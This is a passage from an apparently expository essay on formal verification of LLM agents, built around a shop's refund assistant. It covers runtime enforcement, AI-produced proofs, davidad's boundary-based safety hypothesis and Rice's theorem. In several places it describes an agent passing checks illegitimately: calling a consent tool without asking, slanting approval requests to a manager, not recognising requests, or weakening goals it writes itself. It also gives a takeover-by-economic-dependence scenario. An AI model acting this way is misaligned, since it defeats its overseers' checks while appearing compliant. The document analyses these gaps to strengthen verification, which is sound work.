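| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93% | 77% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-5 alone | 92% | 71% | 71% | 38% |
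| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 43% |

Newer models have since replaced all three. The theorem predicts the full conformance, so the utility figures are more informative. They rise with Agent-C in every case, partly because an agent that completes a task by breaking the policy gets no credit. In the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B with Agent-C broke no rules but still failed almost two-thirds of the time.

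For each setting, Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the harmful thing in five of the 17 shop tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. Because the checks take time, Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds on an ordinary task with Agent-C, compared with 333 without it.

A score of 100% means the agent obeyed the formal rules, which may not match the policy they came from. The shop's policy, for instance, allows refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". The formal rule for gift cards checks only that the payment method's name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool or another rule checks who owns the card, a refund to someone else's card would pass.

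Checking that the customer has agreed to an action is a bigger problem. The policies sometimes require explicit agreement, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed to record it in the trace. But the language model calls this tool, and the rules can refer only to tool calls and stored information, not to the conversation. A model that calls the tool without asking anyone therefore satisfies the rule. In the refund assistant, the output "approved" has to come from something the manager does, such as pressing a button, and not from the model's report that the manager approved.

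### Proofs about the surrounding software

Agent-C, the payment tool and the libraries they use are programs, and a memory error in one of them could let an attacker bypass the rule. Such software can be verified without deciding what counts as an agent, though until recently the obstacle was cost.

The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports that the verified code is 7,500 lines of C and the proof is 200,000 lines. It estimates that the whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years. The online summary *seL4 verification* gives roughly 20 person-years for the verification.

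AI has changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The starting point was fuzz testing, in which a small test program feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of such tests into a mathematical statement. As reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 test programs that

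for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion

An assertion is a condition that programmers expect to be true at some point in the code. A fuzz test might try a billion inputs, whereas the proof covers every input up to the size limit. The work took a few weeks.

The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines, far more than anybody could read, but a small program called a proof checker goes through every step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an excellent use of language models, because the checker rejects nonsense and the model has to try again. Agent-C also uses a much simpler program to decide which of an unreliable model's proposals to accept,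 so in both cases the guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works.

Comparing twenty person-years with a few weeks is not quite like-for-like, because the seL4 theorem establishes much more. It shows that the kernel's C code always behaves exactly as its specification describes. A library that never crashes may still give wrong answers. An image library, for example, could turn every picture upside down without crashing. The 239 results also apply only to the code that the test programs reach, in single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V processors. However, they cover the compiled machine code, whereas the original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct.

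Claude also proved some results closer to seL4's. According to OpenNET, Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behavior. Because that description could itself have been wrong, it was still worthwhile for the researchers to compare the interpreter with the usual one on 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

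Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. Their example is the Claude Agent SDK, software for building the program around a language model. One of Anthropic's engineers had Claude translate the SDK into a formal language, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, errors that depend on the order in which things happen. The refund assistant's premature note is an error of this kind. Tolmach and Klaus think the exercise was useful and found real bugs, but didn't establish that the code was correct.

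### What the language model can still do

Suppose the shop installs Agent-C and also proves that the payment tool does exactly what its specification requires. The language model can still make a bad choice that the rules allow. If it requests a $400 payment to a customer who was owed $40, and the manager has approved the order, the payment tool will send the $400, because the verified software treats the model's output only as data.

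The shop can forbid this mistake by adding the amount to the rule, but other mistakes are harder to forbid. Agent-C passes the model's replies on to the customer and checks only whether the run may end, so a reply could promise a refund that the shop will never pay, or repeat private information obtained through a permitted call. The model also writes the request that the manager reads. If the request describes a suspicious claim as routine, the manager may approve it, and the trace will show no violation.

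People who favour verifying actions can accept all this. They never claimed to prove that a language model chooses well, and a shop that can rule out unapproved payments benefits even if its assistant is otherwise mediocre. But the approach works best where somebody can list the dangerous actions in advance and each one must pass through a checkpoint.

### Rules that mention agents

The refund rule doesn't need the word "agent" because everything it mentions is recorded. A customer is a row in a database table, and an approval is an output in the trace. Rules for much more powerful systems can't rely on such records. "Never harm anyone" covers far more actions than anybody could list, and formalizing it requires defining who counts as "anyone".

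The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has proposed a way to state such rules. His plan, which anticipated the research programme now called Guaranteed Safe AI, was to have people and AI systems build a mathematical model of the world, and to let a powerful AI carry out only plans that provably meet safety requirements in that model. The requirements could not contain all of human ethics, which nobody knows how to formalise. He therefore put forward the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, named after the branch of logic that deals with what is permitted and forbidden. It holds that a set of features *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ exists that people can understand, where each feature gives every finite run of the world model a number that is zero or negative, such that:

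- if every feature is close to 0, humanity is very likely to avoid an existential catastrophe, such as extinction;
- it is feasible, with high probability, to keep every feature at 0 using technology within reach.

A feature measures how badly a run violates one prohibition, and 0 means no violation. The set of prohibitions has to be strong enough to rule out killing everyone, but it can be much weaker than a full specification of what a wise person would want.

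Davidad's favourite candidate for the prohibition is that the AI must not violate *boundaries*. A living thing keeps its inside apart from its surroundings, as a cell does with its membrane, and many wrongs consist of breaking through. One way to formalise this is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables *B* that screens off the inside from the outside:

P(inside, outside | B) = P(inside | B) · P(outside | B)

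Once *B* is known, the state of the outside gives no further information about the inside. Violence and pandemics break through a person's boundary from outside, but cancer develops within it, so an AI that only protected boundaries would do nothing about cancer. Davidad accepts this because the aim is for humanity to survive, not to solve every problem.

He has also suggested how to combine the violations into one number. For each citizen *i*, let *b*ᵢ measure violations of their boundary and *r*ᵢ any shortfall in their access to natural resources, both zero or negative. The value of a run is then

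U(run) = the minimum, over all citizens i, of min(bᵢ, rᵢ)

If a plan leaves a million people at 0 and one person at −5, its value is −5, so the AI can't make up for harming one person by helping others. The drawback is that once somebody is at −5, bringing more people down to −5 doesn't lower the plan's value any further.

One critic of the proposal doubts that any finite set of such rules would make people safe. An AI could take over the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining the machines. Everybody would starve, even though the AI had crossed nobody's boundary. A defender replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would amount to theft. That may be right, but it adds promises to the list of things to formalise, and it doesn't cover an AI that never promised anything. Davidad's term for resources might help,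 though people with plenty of land and water can still starve if nobody remembers how to farm.

Other examples, such as surgeons cutting into their patients, suggest that the rule forbids too much. The defender answers that the patients have consented, but he adds that consent doesn't excuse every violation, so the specification must define when it does. These counterexamples show that nobody has found a sufficient set of rules yet. But the hypothesis is only that one exists, and a few counterexamples to early candidates can't refute that.

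Even a perfect definition of a boundary would not settle whose boundaries an AI must protect, since a rock or a company can also have a Markov blanket. If the rule protects people and other agents, as seems natural, the verifier again needs a definition of an agent, which this approach was meant to avoid. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, bacteria and thermostats are agents, so an AI that protected every agent's boundary could neither prescribe antibiotics nor replace a thermostat. Under Luck and d'Inverno's, it would have to protect a coffee cup while somebody was drinking from it.

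A loose definition causes more problems here than in the shop. In the shop, a broad definition was the cautious choice because it left fewer programs exempt from the approval rule. When the definition determines whom to protect, a broad one can make the specification impossible to satisfy, which would violate the second condition of the hypothesis. For example, if it covers both a patient and the infection, no treatment can spare both. A narrow definition makes the rule easier to satisfy but leaves more beings unprotected.

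One could avoid the word "agent" by protecting only living human beings. This is probably the most workable version, since people rarely disagree about who counts as a living human. But Davidad has written of protecting "existing sentient beings", and of citizens who may include AIs, and no public register lists either group.

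## Whether the listed properties can be stated and decided formally

If no register lists the agents, a verifier has to recognise them by their properties. This requires a formula for each property and a way to decide whether a given system satisfies that formula. These are separate problems, because a formula can be exact even if no algorithm can decide it for every system.

### Six items and their formal versions

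Most of the lists include some form of six properties, and each has at least one reasonable formal version:

| Property | Formal version | What a tool has to examine | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping state | After two histories that end in the same input, the program can act differently | The program's memory in the system model | What counts as memory |
| Acting on the environment | Some run reaches a state that the program has changed | All reachable states | Which variables are the environment |
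| Reacting | Every relevant event gets a response within *k* steps | Each run separately | The events and the number *k* |
| Autonomy | The program does the same with instructions as without | Runs in pairs | What counts as an instruction |
| Pursuing a goal | For some admissible goal, no other way of acting would do better | Each goal, and the alternatives to what the program does | Which goals are admissible |
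| Adapting | After a change in the environment, the program comes to act differently and does better for it | Runs in several system models | Which changes, and how long the program has |

An ordinary model checker can check for state, action and reaction. The faulty refund assistant keeps state, for example, because after a restart it either pays or asks the manager, depending on the note in its memory. It counts as acting on its environment because the formula EF paid is true, meaning that some run reaches a state in which the refund has been paid. Autonomy, goals and adaptation are harder to check, because no single run is enough to decide whether a system has them.

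### Reacting and autonomy in the refund assistant

Wooldridge and Jennings require an agent to respond to changes "in good time". If F≤k means "within *k* steps", a formal version for the refund assistant is

G(requested → F≤k answered)

Suppose the repaired assistant takes one step to ask the manager, waits at most ten steps for a reply, and takes one step to tell the customer about the decision or the delay. The formula is then true for *k* = 12 and false for *k* = 11. The deadline also turns a liveness property into a safety property, because a run violates it once twelve steps have passed and the customer has heard nothing.

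For autonomy, let c(r) be the customers' messages in a run *r*, m(r) the manager's messages, and a(r) the assistant's actions. A strict version is

for all runs r and r′: c(r) = c(r′) → a(r) = a(r′)

An assistant is autonomous in this sense only if the manager's messages make no difference to what it does. The refund assistant fails this test because it pays when the manager approves and not otherwise. Any assistant that sometimes pays and always obeys G(paid → approved) also fails, because it couldn't pay if the customers were the same but the manager approved nothing. A shop that wants refunds paid would therefore have to choose between an autonomous assistant and a safe one.

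The conflict disappears if the shop counts the manager's decision as information about the environment, like a customer's message, and not as an instruction. Another solution is a looser version of autonomy:

for every run r there is a run r′ such that c(r′) = c(r), m(r′) is empty, and the assistant answers every request in r′

This version requires only that the assistant can manage without help. The assistant passes only because its time limit makes it tell customers about the delay even if the manager never writes. All these versions are plausible readings of "autonomous", but they give different results for the same program, which an English definition would not have shown.

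### Why comparisons between runs need other tools

Alpern and Schneider's definition of a property as a set of runs is too narrow to express the strict version of autonomy. Consider three assistants that each handle one refund. Assistant A always pays and assistant B always declines, whatever the manager writes, so both are autonomous. Assistant C isn't autonomous, because it pays if the manager approves and declines otherwise. But every run of C is also a run of A or of B, so any set that contains all the runs of A and B also contains all the runs of C. Therefore, there is no set of runs such that an assistant is autonomous exactly when all its runs belong to the set.

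A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on the whole collection of runs. Security researchers use hyperproperties to express that a program doesn't leak a secret, which holds if changing the secret makes no visible difference.

To check the strict version, a model checker can run two copies of the assistant side by side, give them the same customers but different managers, and search for a state in which their actions differ. This is an ordinary search, but it squares the number of states, so eight become 64 and a million become a trillion. The looser version is harder to check because refuting it means showing that a run has *no* suitable partner, which no single pair of runs can show.

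Runtime enforcement doesn't help here, because Agent-C, the enforcement system from the previous section, has access to only one trace. When assistant C makes a payment, the trace doesn't show what C would have done without the approval.

Tools for verifying neural networks have only recently gained a standard way to express such comparisons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between these tools, which introduced a new specification format this year. Unlike the old format, the new one can describe several applications of the same network, so users can state directly that a network is monotonic, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output.

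Checking goal pursuit requires more, because it means comparing the program with alternatives that it never carries out. If there are three possible actions in each of eight states, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 fixed ways of acting. With twenty states there are about 3.5 billion. Planning algorithms can often find the best one without listing them all, but only if someone supplies the goal. If any goal is allowed, every deterministic program trivially meets the condition, so there is nothing left to compute.

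### What a threshold loses

If a property comes in degrees, a theorem about "all agents" needs a threshold, and the threshold discards information. Suppose the shop measures autonomy by the share of refunds that an assistant settles without human help, and requires 90%. The theorem then covers an assistant at 91% but not one at 89%, although they differ by only one refund in fifty, and it applies equally to assistants at 91% and 100%, which differ much more. If the shop combines several scores into one, it also imposes a ranking that the list didn't contain.

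A share of refunds also depends on how often each run occurs, but the system models so far contain no probabilities. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, lists a specification language for both absolute and statistical requirements as an open problem.

Sometimes a verifier can avoid the threshold by leaving the number in the theorem as a variable. If the refund assistant waits at most *w* steps for the manager, one can prove once, for every *w*, that

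G(requested → F≤(w+2) answered)

This covers both fast and slow assistants and still distinguishes them, because waiting time is a quantity in the system model. Bent's three levels of autonomy are not quantities in that model, so someone would first have to say what they measure.

### Formulas need something to refer to

Joseph Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking, has made a more general objection to formalising human-like properties. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for agents that run telecommunication networks in place of human engineers. It objects that most work on "responsible" or "ethical" AI lacks a foundation because nobody has connected these properties to a semantic model.

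A semantic model determines whether the simplest statements are true in each state, and logic then determines the truth of every statement built from them. In the refund assistant, *paid* and *approved* are each true or false in every state, so G(paid → approved) is true or false of every run. "The assistant acts ethically" has no truth value until someone specifies which facts about the assistant would make it true.

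Sifakis and colleagues distinguish *behavioural* properties, which concern inputs and outputs, from *cognitive* properties, which depend on what the system knows and how it reasons. They count goal-orientation, rationality, and obedience to ethical and legal norms as cognitive. They argue that deciding whether an agent acts ethically requires knowing whether it is aware of the ethical rules. Their own architecture includes a store of knowledge, so it could serve as a semantic model if a verifier can read that store. This is possible for BDI agents but not, at present, for language models.

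They also divide systems into *technical* ones, whose inputs and outputs have an exact mathematical description, and *non-technical* ones, whose inputs or outputs need interpretation, such as language or images. A chess program is technical even if it uses a neural network, but ChatGPT is not. They conclude that nobody can objectively validate the correctness of non-technical systems.

This is too strong for individual requirements. The refund assistant is non-technical because it reads customers' messages, but whether it paid before the manager pressed a button is objective. The distinction works better when applied to each fact in the formula. *Approved* comes from the button and needs no interpretation, but somebody has to decide whether "I'm thinking of sending this back" counts as *requested*. If the language model decides, the assistant can satisfy G(requested → F answered) by failing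 to recognise requests.

### From English to a formal language

Even if the facts are clear, people usually state requirements in English, and they increasingly ask language models to translate them into a formal language. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the translation preserves the meaning. It used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which one file describes the possible actions and another gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. Each language model received the first file and an English description, and had to write the second file.

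The test problems involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. In one, block 1 stands alone and block 2 is on block 3, and the task is to turn each tower upside down. Suppose a model writes a problem file whose only goal is "block 3 is on block 2". A planning program can find a plan for this file, but the file is wrong because its goal also permits block 1 to end up on top of block 3, which the task doesn't allow.

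To detect such errors, Zuo and colleagues add to each goal everything that must be true whenever the goal is reached. They then turn the model's file and the correct one into graphs of objects and facts, and test whether the graphs match. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with extra training on the task, reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues use this range as evidence that writing the specification, not checking it, is the obstacle to verifying LLM agents.

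Many of the errors came from models that declared types of object, such as "ball" or "room", although the file they were given didn't use types. When the researchers ignored types, accuracy rose considerably, so part of the gap comes from mistakes in notation. The models are also more than two years old. On the other hand, the task was easier than most real ones. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that the benchmark supplies the description of the actions and covers only three classical domains.

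A more recent result is better, though on a different benchmark. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write both PDDL files, using only feedback from a planning program. It solved 70.8% of the tasks, and 66.3% faithfully. They say the figures differ because the model writes the specification, so it can succeed by weakening the goal or dropping a constraint, and the planning program has no access to the original request.

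A model checker has the same blind spot. Suppose a language model translates "no refund goes out before a manager approves it" as

G(approved → F paid)

This formula is well formed, but it means that every approved refund eventually gets paid. The run that exposed the faulty assistant, in which it paid without approval, satisfies the formula. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed temporal logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but that no study they reviewed got errors of meaning below 10% in open-ended tasks.

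Zuo and colleagues could measure the errors because each description had a known correct translation. "Autonomous" has no such translation, since the strict and loose formulas above would each match what some people mean by the word. A better translator wouldn't remove the need to choose between them.

### No procedure for every agent

For most formulas, no program can determine for every agent whether the agent satisfies them, even if everyone has agreed on the formulas.

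The reason is a theorem about the behaviour of programs that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. A program's behaviour is the output it gives, if any, for each input. A property of behaviour is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

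The refund assistant illustrates why:

1. Take any program *q*, and write an assistant that obeys the approval rule but also carries out one step of *q* before each of its own actions.
2. If *q* ever finishes, the assistant pays the next refund without asking.
3. This assistant always obeys the rule exactly if *q* never finishes. A procedure that could judge every assistant could therefore determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

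Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies Rice's theorem to agents in general. An agent, in his model, is a function that takes the history of its actions and inputs and returns the next action. A standard of conduct is a set *G* of good histories. *G* must contain some histories but not all, and it must always leave the agent a good option. An agent passes if it never turns a good history into a bad one. The proof goes roughly as follows:

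1. Some agent passes, namely one that picks a good action after every good history.
2. Some agent fails. Take a bad history and remove its last action and input, repeatedly if necessary, until what remains is good. An agent that responds to this good history with the action just removed has turned it into a bad one.
3. Passing is therefore a non-trivial property of behaviour, and by Rice's theorem no procedure decides it for every agent.

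Step 1 has a gap. In Jilk's model the agent acts before it receives the next input, so it needs one action that is good whichever input follows. His condition guarantees only that each possible input has some action that is good with it. Jilk defines an extra condition that would ensure a single action works for every input, but the theorem doesn't include it. Rice's theorem also requires that a computer could run the agent that passes. The shop's rule has neither problem, because an assistant that never pays anybody always passes and is easy to write.

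The properties that define an agent are no easier to decide than the properties a system is required to have. Whether a program reacts within twelve steps, or acts the same with and without instructions, is also a non-trivial fact about its behaviour. Rice's theorem does not apply to the loosest version of goal pursuit, but only because every program satisfies it.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every agent, but it still allows many proofs about particular systems. A verifier usually has to check only one agent, and may know how it works. Jilk notes, for example, that an agent with no outputs obviously passes. The theorem also allows a procedure that gives up on difficult cases, as Agent-C does when its solver runs out of time.

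Jilk worried mainly about the work individual proofs would take, since developers would need a new one after each change to the code. He thought this burden would stay very high without a breakthrough in theorem proving. Claude produced proofs for 239 test programs in a few weeks, which suggests that the breakthrough has come for ordinary software.

### Ways around the theorem

Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory. If a system model has finitely many states, a model checker can visit all of them and always decide whether a property holds. Real computers have finite memory too, but one gigabyte has 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, so engineers have to leave most of the detail out of the model. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that applies this approach to workflow graphs, which fix in advance the order in which an agent program may call its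 components. It checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. More than half of the 18 workflows it examined violated a policy requiring human approval for certain steps. But most deployed agents choose their next step while running, so they have no complete graph to check.

Verifiers can also limit how far ahead they look. If a program responds to each input within a known time and has finitely many possible inputs, a verifier can run it on all of them for a fixed number of steps. The result applies only to that number of steps, unless the search has already covered every state the program can reach. The repaired refund assistant, for example, can reach only four states, the last of them after three steps, so a three-step search covers them all. For longer tasks, the step limit is a serious restriction. According to Dantas and colleagues, verified agent systems so far handle plans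 of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic programming tasks can take hundreds.

Another approach is to design the system so that a proof is easy. Jilk proposes a "deontological governor", a small program that checks each proposed action much as Agent-C does. Developers can verify the governor once and then change the agent as they like. But the rules must be decidable, and Jilk describes a case where they aren't. If an agent can write and start other programs, a natural rule is that it may start only programs that will obey the rules. The governor would have to decide whether any given program will obey them, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible in general. Jilk suggests requiring every new program to use the same governor, which limits the kinds of program the agent can create. In the shop, putting the check in front of the payment tool has the same effect.

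Developers can also train neural networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one image classifier trained this way classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, a verifier could prove that no permitted change to the pixels would produce an error. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proven share fell to 60.3%, and the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images.

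The remaining option is to accept a probability. The calculation used earlier for the 300 test refunds shows that the shop needs 29,956 random tests without a violation to be 95% confident that an assistant breaks a rule in fewer than 0.01% of its refunds. At a rate of 0.01%, 10,000 refunds a month would still include about one unapproved payment. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the refunds customers will request. It doesn't depend on the assistant's design, however, so the method applies to systems of any size.

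### How large a network tools can verify

None of these methods needs a proof about the language model itself. The obstacle to such a proof is the amount of computation it would take. Rice's theorem does not rule one out, at least for a single pass through the network, which is a fixed calculation on a limited input.

A typical question in the competition is whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs from a given one by at most 1/255 in each pixel. Most of the tools calculate bounds on what each part of the network can output, then divide the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. A network with two neurons is enough to show the method. Let

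y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1

and suppose the requirement is that *y* stays below 1.5. Each neuron outputs between 0 and 1, so the first bound on *y* is 2, which isn't good enough. The tool then considers negative and positive *x* separately. In each half one of the neurons outputs 0, so *y* is at most 1, and the requirement holds. But each split doubles the number of cases, and a large network may need a great many. One set of test problems encodes logic puzzles as networks, so a fast method for all networks would also be a fast method for a notoriously hard class of puzzles.

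The best tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Claude Code. The tools don't yet have to produce proofs that can be checked, so their results are less secure than checked proofs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-place tool, and name checkable proofs as a long-term aim.

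The largest network had 138 million parameters. Gemma 2, the larger of the language models mentioned above, has almost 200 times as many. The gap is wider for transformers, the architecture that language models use. The set of problems devoted to transformers used two image classifiers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, whose designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. Gemma 2 is about 355,000 times the size of the larger classifier.

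Faster computers wouldn't close the whole gap, because it is also unclear what to prove. There is no equivalent of "1/255 in each pixel" for a sentence. One set of problems in the competition comes close. A language model turns sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the lists. Researchers generated rephrasings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The tool must prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof covers only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, and a rephrasing that nobody generated may lie outside the box. More generally, according to *Science of Safe AI*, formal verification often can't handle properties that concern meaning, because they have no mathematical expression.

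For the approval rule, the shop can avoid all this by letting the language model in the system model choose any available action. That method fails for most defining properties. The search then includes runs in which the assistant ignores its customers, so it can't establish that the assistant pursues the goal of settling refunds. It also includes two runs with identical messages and different actions, so the check for autonomy fails even if the real language model would have acted the same way in both. EF paid is true whenever the surrounding program permits payments, although a language model that never requests one would affect nobody's money. Reacting within a deadline is an exception, because the surrounding program can enforce the deadline whatever the language model does.

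## Whether a property can be assigned to a system with many components

The refund assistant reacts within twelve steps solely because of its surrounding program, so "the agent reacts in time" does not specify which part reacts. Other properties on the lists are ambiguous in the same way, and the ambiguity is harder to resolve if a shop runs many copies of an assistant at once and people make some of the decisions. Choosing a reference frame includes choosing the system's boundary, which matters here because verifiers usually prove properties of one component at a time and then want to draw a conclusion about the whole system.

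### Where the refund assistant ends

Three list items give different results as the boundary moves outwards:

| What counts as the agent | Remembers a case between calls | Can send money | Settles a refund without outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model | No | No, it only produces text | No |
| The program and its memory | Yes | Only through a tool outside the boundary | No, the model chooses the actions |
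| One running instance: model, program, memory and payment tool | Yes | Yes | No, a manager must approve |
| One instance and the manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two instances with separate memories | Yes, but neither can read the other's | Yes | No, a manager must approve |

The language model fails the earlier formal test for keeping state. If the program calls it twice with the same text, each possible answer has the same probability both times, whatever happened in between. The model can refer back to order 17 only because the program stores the conversation and resends all of it with every call.

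The goal is harder to assign to one component. Suppose the program's standing instructions tell the model to settle refunds. If the shop replaces the model and keeps the instructions, the assistant still tries to settle refunds, perhaps less well. The goal changes if the shop keeps the model but tells it to sell extended warranties instead. So the goal seems to lie in the instructions, but a program with those instructions and no model would do nothing about refunds. Other goals belong only to the group of instances. An instance that handles one conversation and then ends, for example, can't aim to keep the month's refunds below $50,000.

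The choice of system boundary also affects required properties. If the boundary includes only the language model, a developer could prove that the model never makes a payment without approval, simply because the model itself makes no payments.

### Picking out an entity inside a larger system

One could try to find the boundary in the behaviour of the whole system instead of drawing it by hand. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, attempted this for systems of many variables that change step by step, where the probabilities for each step depend only on the step before. An example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off and all follow the same rule. Some patterns in it, called gliders, look like objects that travel across the grid and keep their shape, but the cells that make up a glider change as it moves.

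Biehl argues that a definition of an entity must not rule out anything that known agents or lifelike patterns do. This gives three conditions:

- An entity can extend over several variables and several moments.
- It can occupy different variables at different times, as a glider does. A running instance of the refund assistant does this as well if a cloud provider moves it to another server.
- It can turn out differently, or not exist at all, if the system starts differently.

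The usual formal model, in which the agent is a fixed list of variables, fails the last two conditions. Biehl therefore defines entities as patterns, where a pattern is a set of variables at particular times together with their values. To decide which patterns count, he measures how strongly the parts of a pattern belong together. For a pattern *x* and a way π of dividing it into parts, the measure is

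mi_π(x) = log₂ ( P(x) / the product of P(b) over all parts b in π )

The measure is positive if the parts of a pattern occur together more often than if they were independent. A pattern is an entity if the measure is positive for every way of dividing it, so that every part makes the rest more probable.

Suppose the manager approves half of all requests, and the assistant notes each approval in its memory and pays exactly when the note is there. Take the pattern "approved, noted, paid". Each part has a probability of 1/2, and so does the whole pattern. Dividing it into three parts gives log₂(0.5 / 0.125) = 2. Dividing it into one part and a pair gives log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1, whichever part is alone. All the values are positive, so the pattern is an entity that includes the manager's decision. But "noted, paid" also scores 1, so it is an entity without the manager, and the measure provides no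 way to choose between the two boundaries.

The measure gives a sensible answer for two assistants. If they work independently and each pays in half of all cases, "both pay" has a probability of 0.25 and scores log₂(0.25 / 0.25) = 0, so the pair is not an entity. If they share a budget that only one of them can use each day, and each is equally likely to use it, "the first pays and the second doesn't" has a probability of 0.5 and scores log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1, so the shared budget makes the pair an entity.

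Whether the payment counts as an action under Biehl's definition also depends on the boundary. Roughly, an entity acts at a given moment if a different entity could have been in exactly the same surroundings and done something different next. If the manager is outside the boundary, the surroundings include the approval, which guarantees that the assistant will pay, so the payment isn't an action. If the manager is inside, the surroundings contain only the customer's request, which an entity could have declined, so the payment is an action.

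None of this is ready for use on real software. Twenty variables can be divided into parts in about 52 trillion ways, and Biehl says computing the measure is infeasible for large systems without significant approximations. He also acknowledges that soap bubbles qualify as entities, and that one must still choose which set of patterns to count as entities. The thesis defines perception and action but not goals.

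*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, which Biehl later wrote with Nathaniel Virgo, adds a definition of goals and a constraint on beliefs. An observer may read a system's states as beliefs only if those beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires when new information comes in. The manager's answer should raise the assistant's belief that the refund has approval. The language model's weights don't change when the answer arrives, so any reading of them gives the same belief before and after. The model alone therefore can't count as having learned of the approval, but the model together with the program's memory can.

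### Agency that arises from interaction

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* argues that a whole system can be more of an agent than any of its parts. It defines functional agency by three conditions: the system generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. Systems can meet each condition to different degrees. A language model ranks low on the second because it has only correlations between prompts and responses. A self-driving car ranks higher because it models what steering and braking will do.

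The position paper claims that feedback between simple agents, people and their surroundings can supply what the individual models lack. The refund assistant is a modest example. Its language model may only associate failed payments with expired cards, but the program can have the payment tool try another card and report the result. The assistant as a whole can therefore test whether the card was the cause.

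Interaction between components can also produce faults that no single component has. In a simulated workplace, an agent that couldn't find a certain user gave another user the name it was looking for. Renaming a user and looking one up can each work as designed, but combining them this way still defeats the purpose of the task.

Philosophers have debated for much longer whether a group can be an agent. The best-known modern defence is by Christian List and Philip Pettit, who start from a problem about voting. Suppose three instances of the assistant vote on claims, and a refund is due if and only if the item has come back and the deadline hasn't passed:

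| | Item is back | Within the deadline | Refund is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Instance 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each instance's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. The group could avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and deriving the third answer from them, but it would then pay a refund that two of its three members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group has attitudes of its own if it keeps its judgements consistent and acts on them, because its view on a question can't be inferred from its members' views on that question.

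The main objection to treating a group as an agent is that the members' votes and the voting procedure determine everything the group does, which leaves nothing for a group agent to explain. Critics also worry that blaming the group lets its members escape blame. List and Pettit accept that the group's attitudes depend entirely on its members, but reply that the dependence is too complicated for the members' separate attitudes to replace the group's in explanations. A verifier doesn't have to settle this dispute, but the system model has to include the voting procedure. A proof that each instance votes for a refund only if it believes one is due doesn't show that a majority believes the refunds the group pays are due, because the procedure might approve a refund without a majority vote for it.

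### Two limits of $100

The same problem arises with plain arithmetic. Suppose the shop may pay each customer at most $100 a day and runs two refund assistants. An engineer proves separately that each assistant never pays a customer more than $100 a day. A customer who writes to both can still receive $200, so the shop can exceed its limit even though both proofs are correct.

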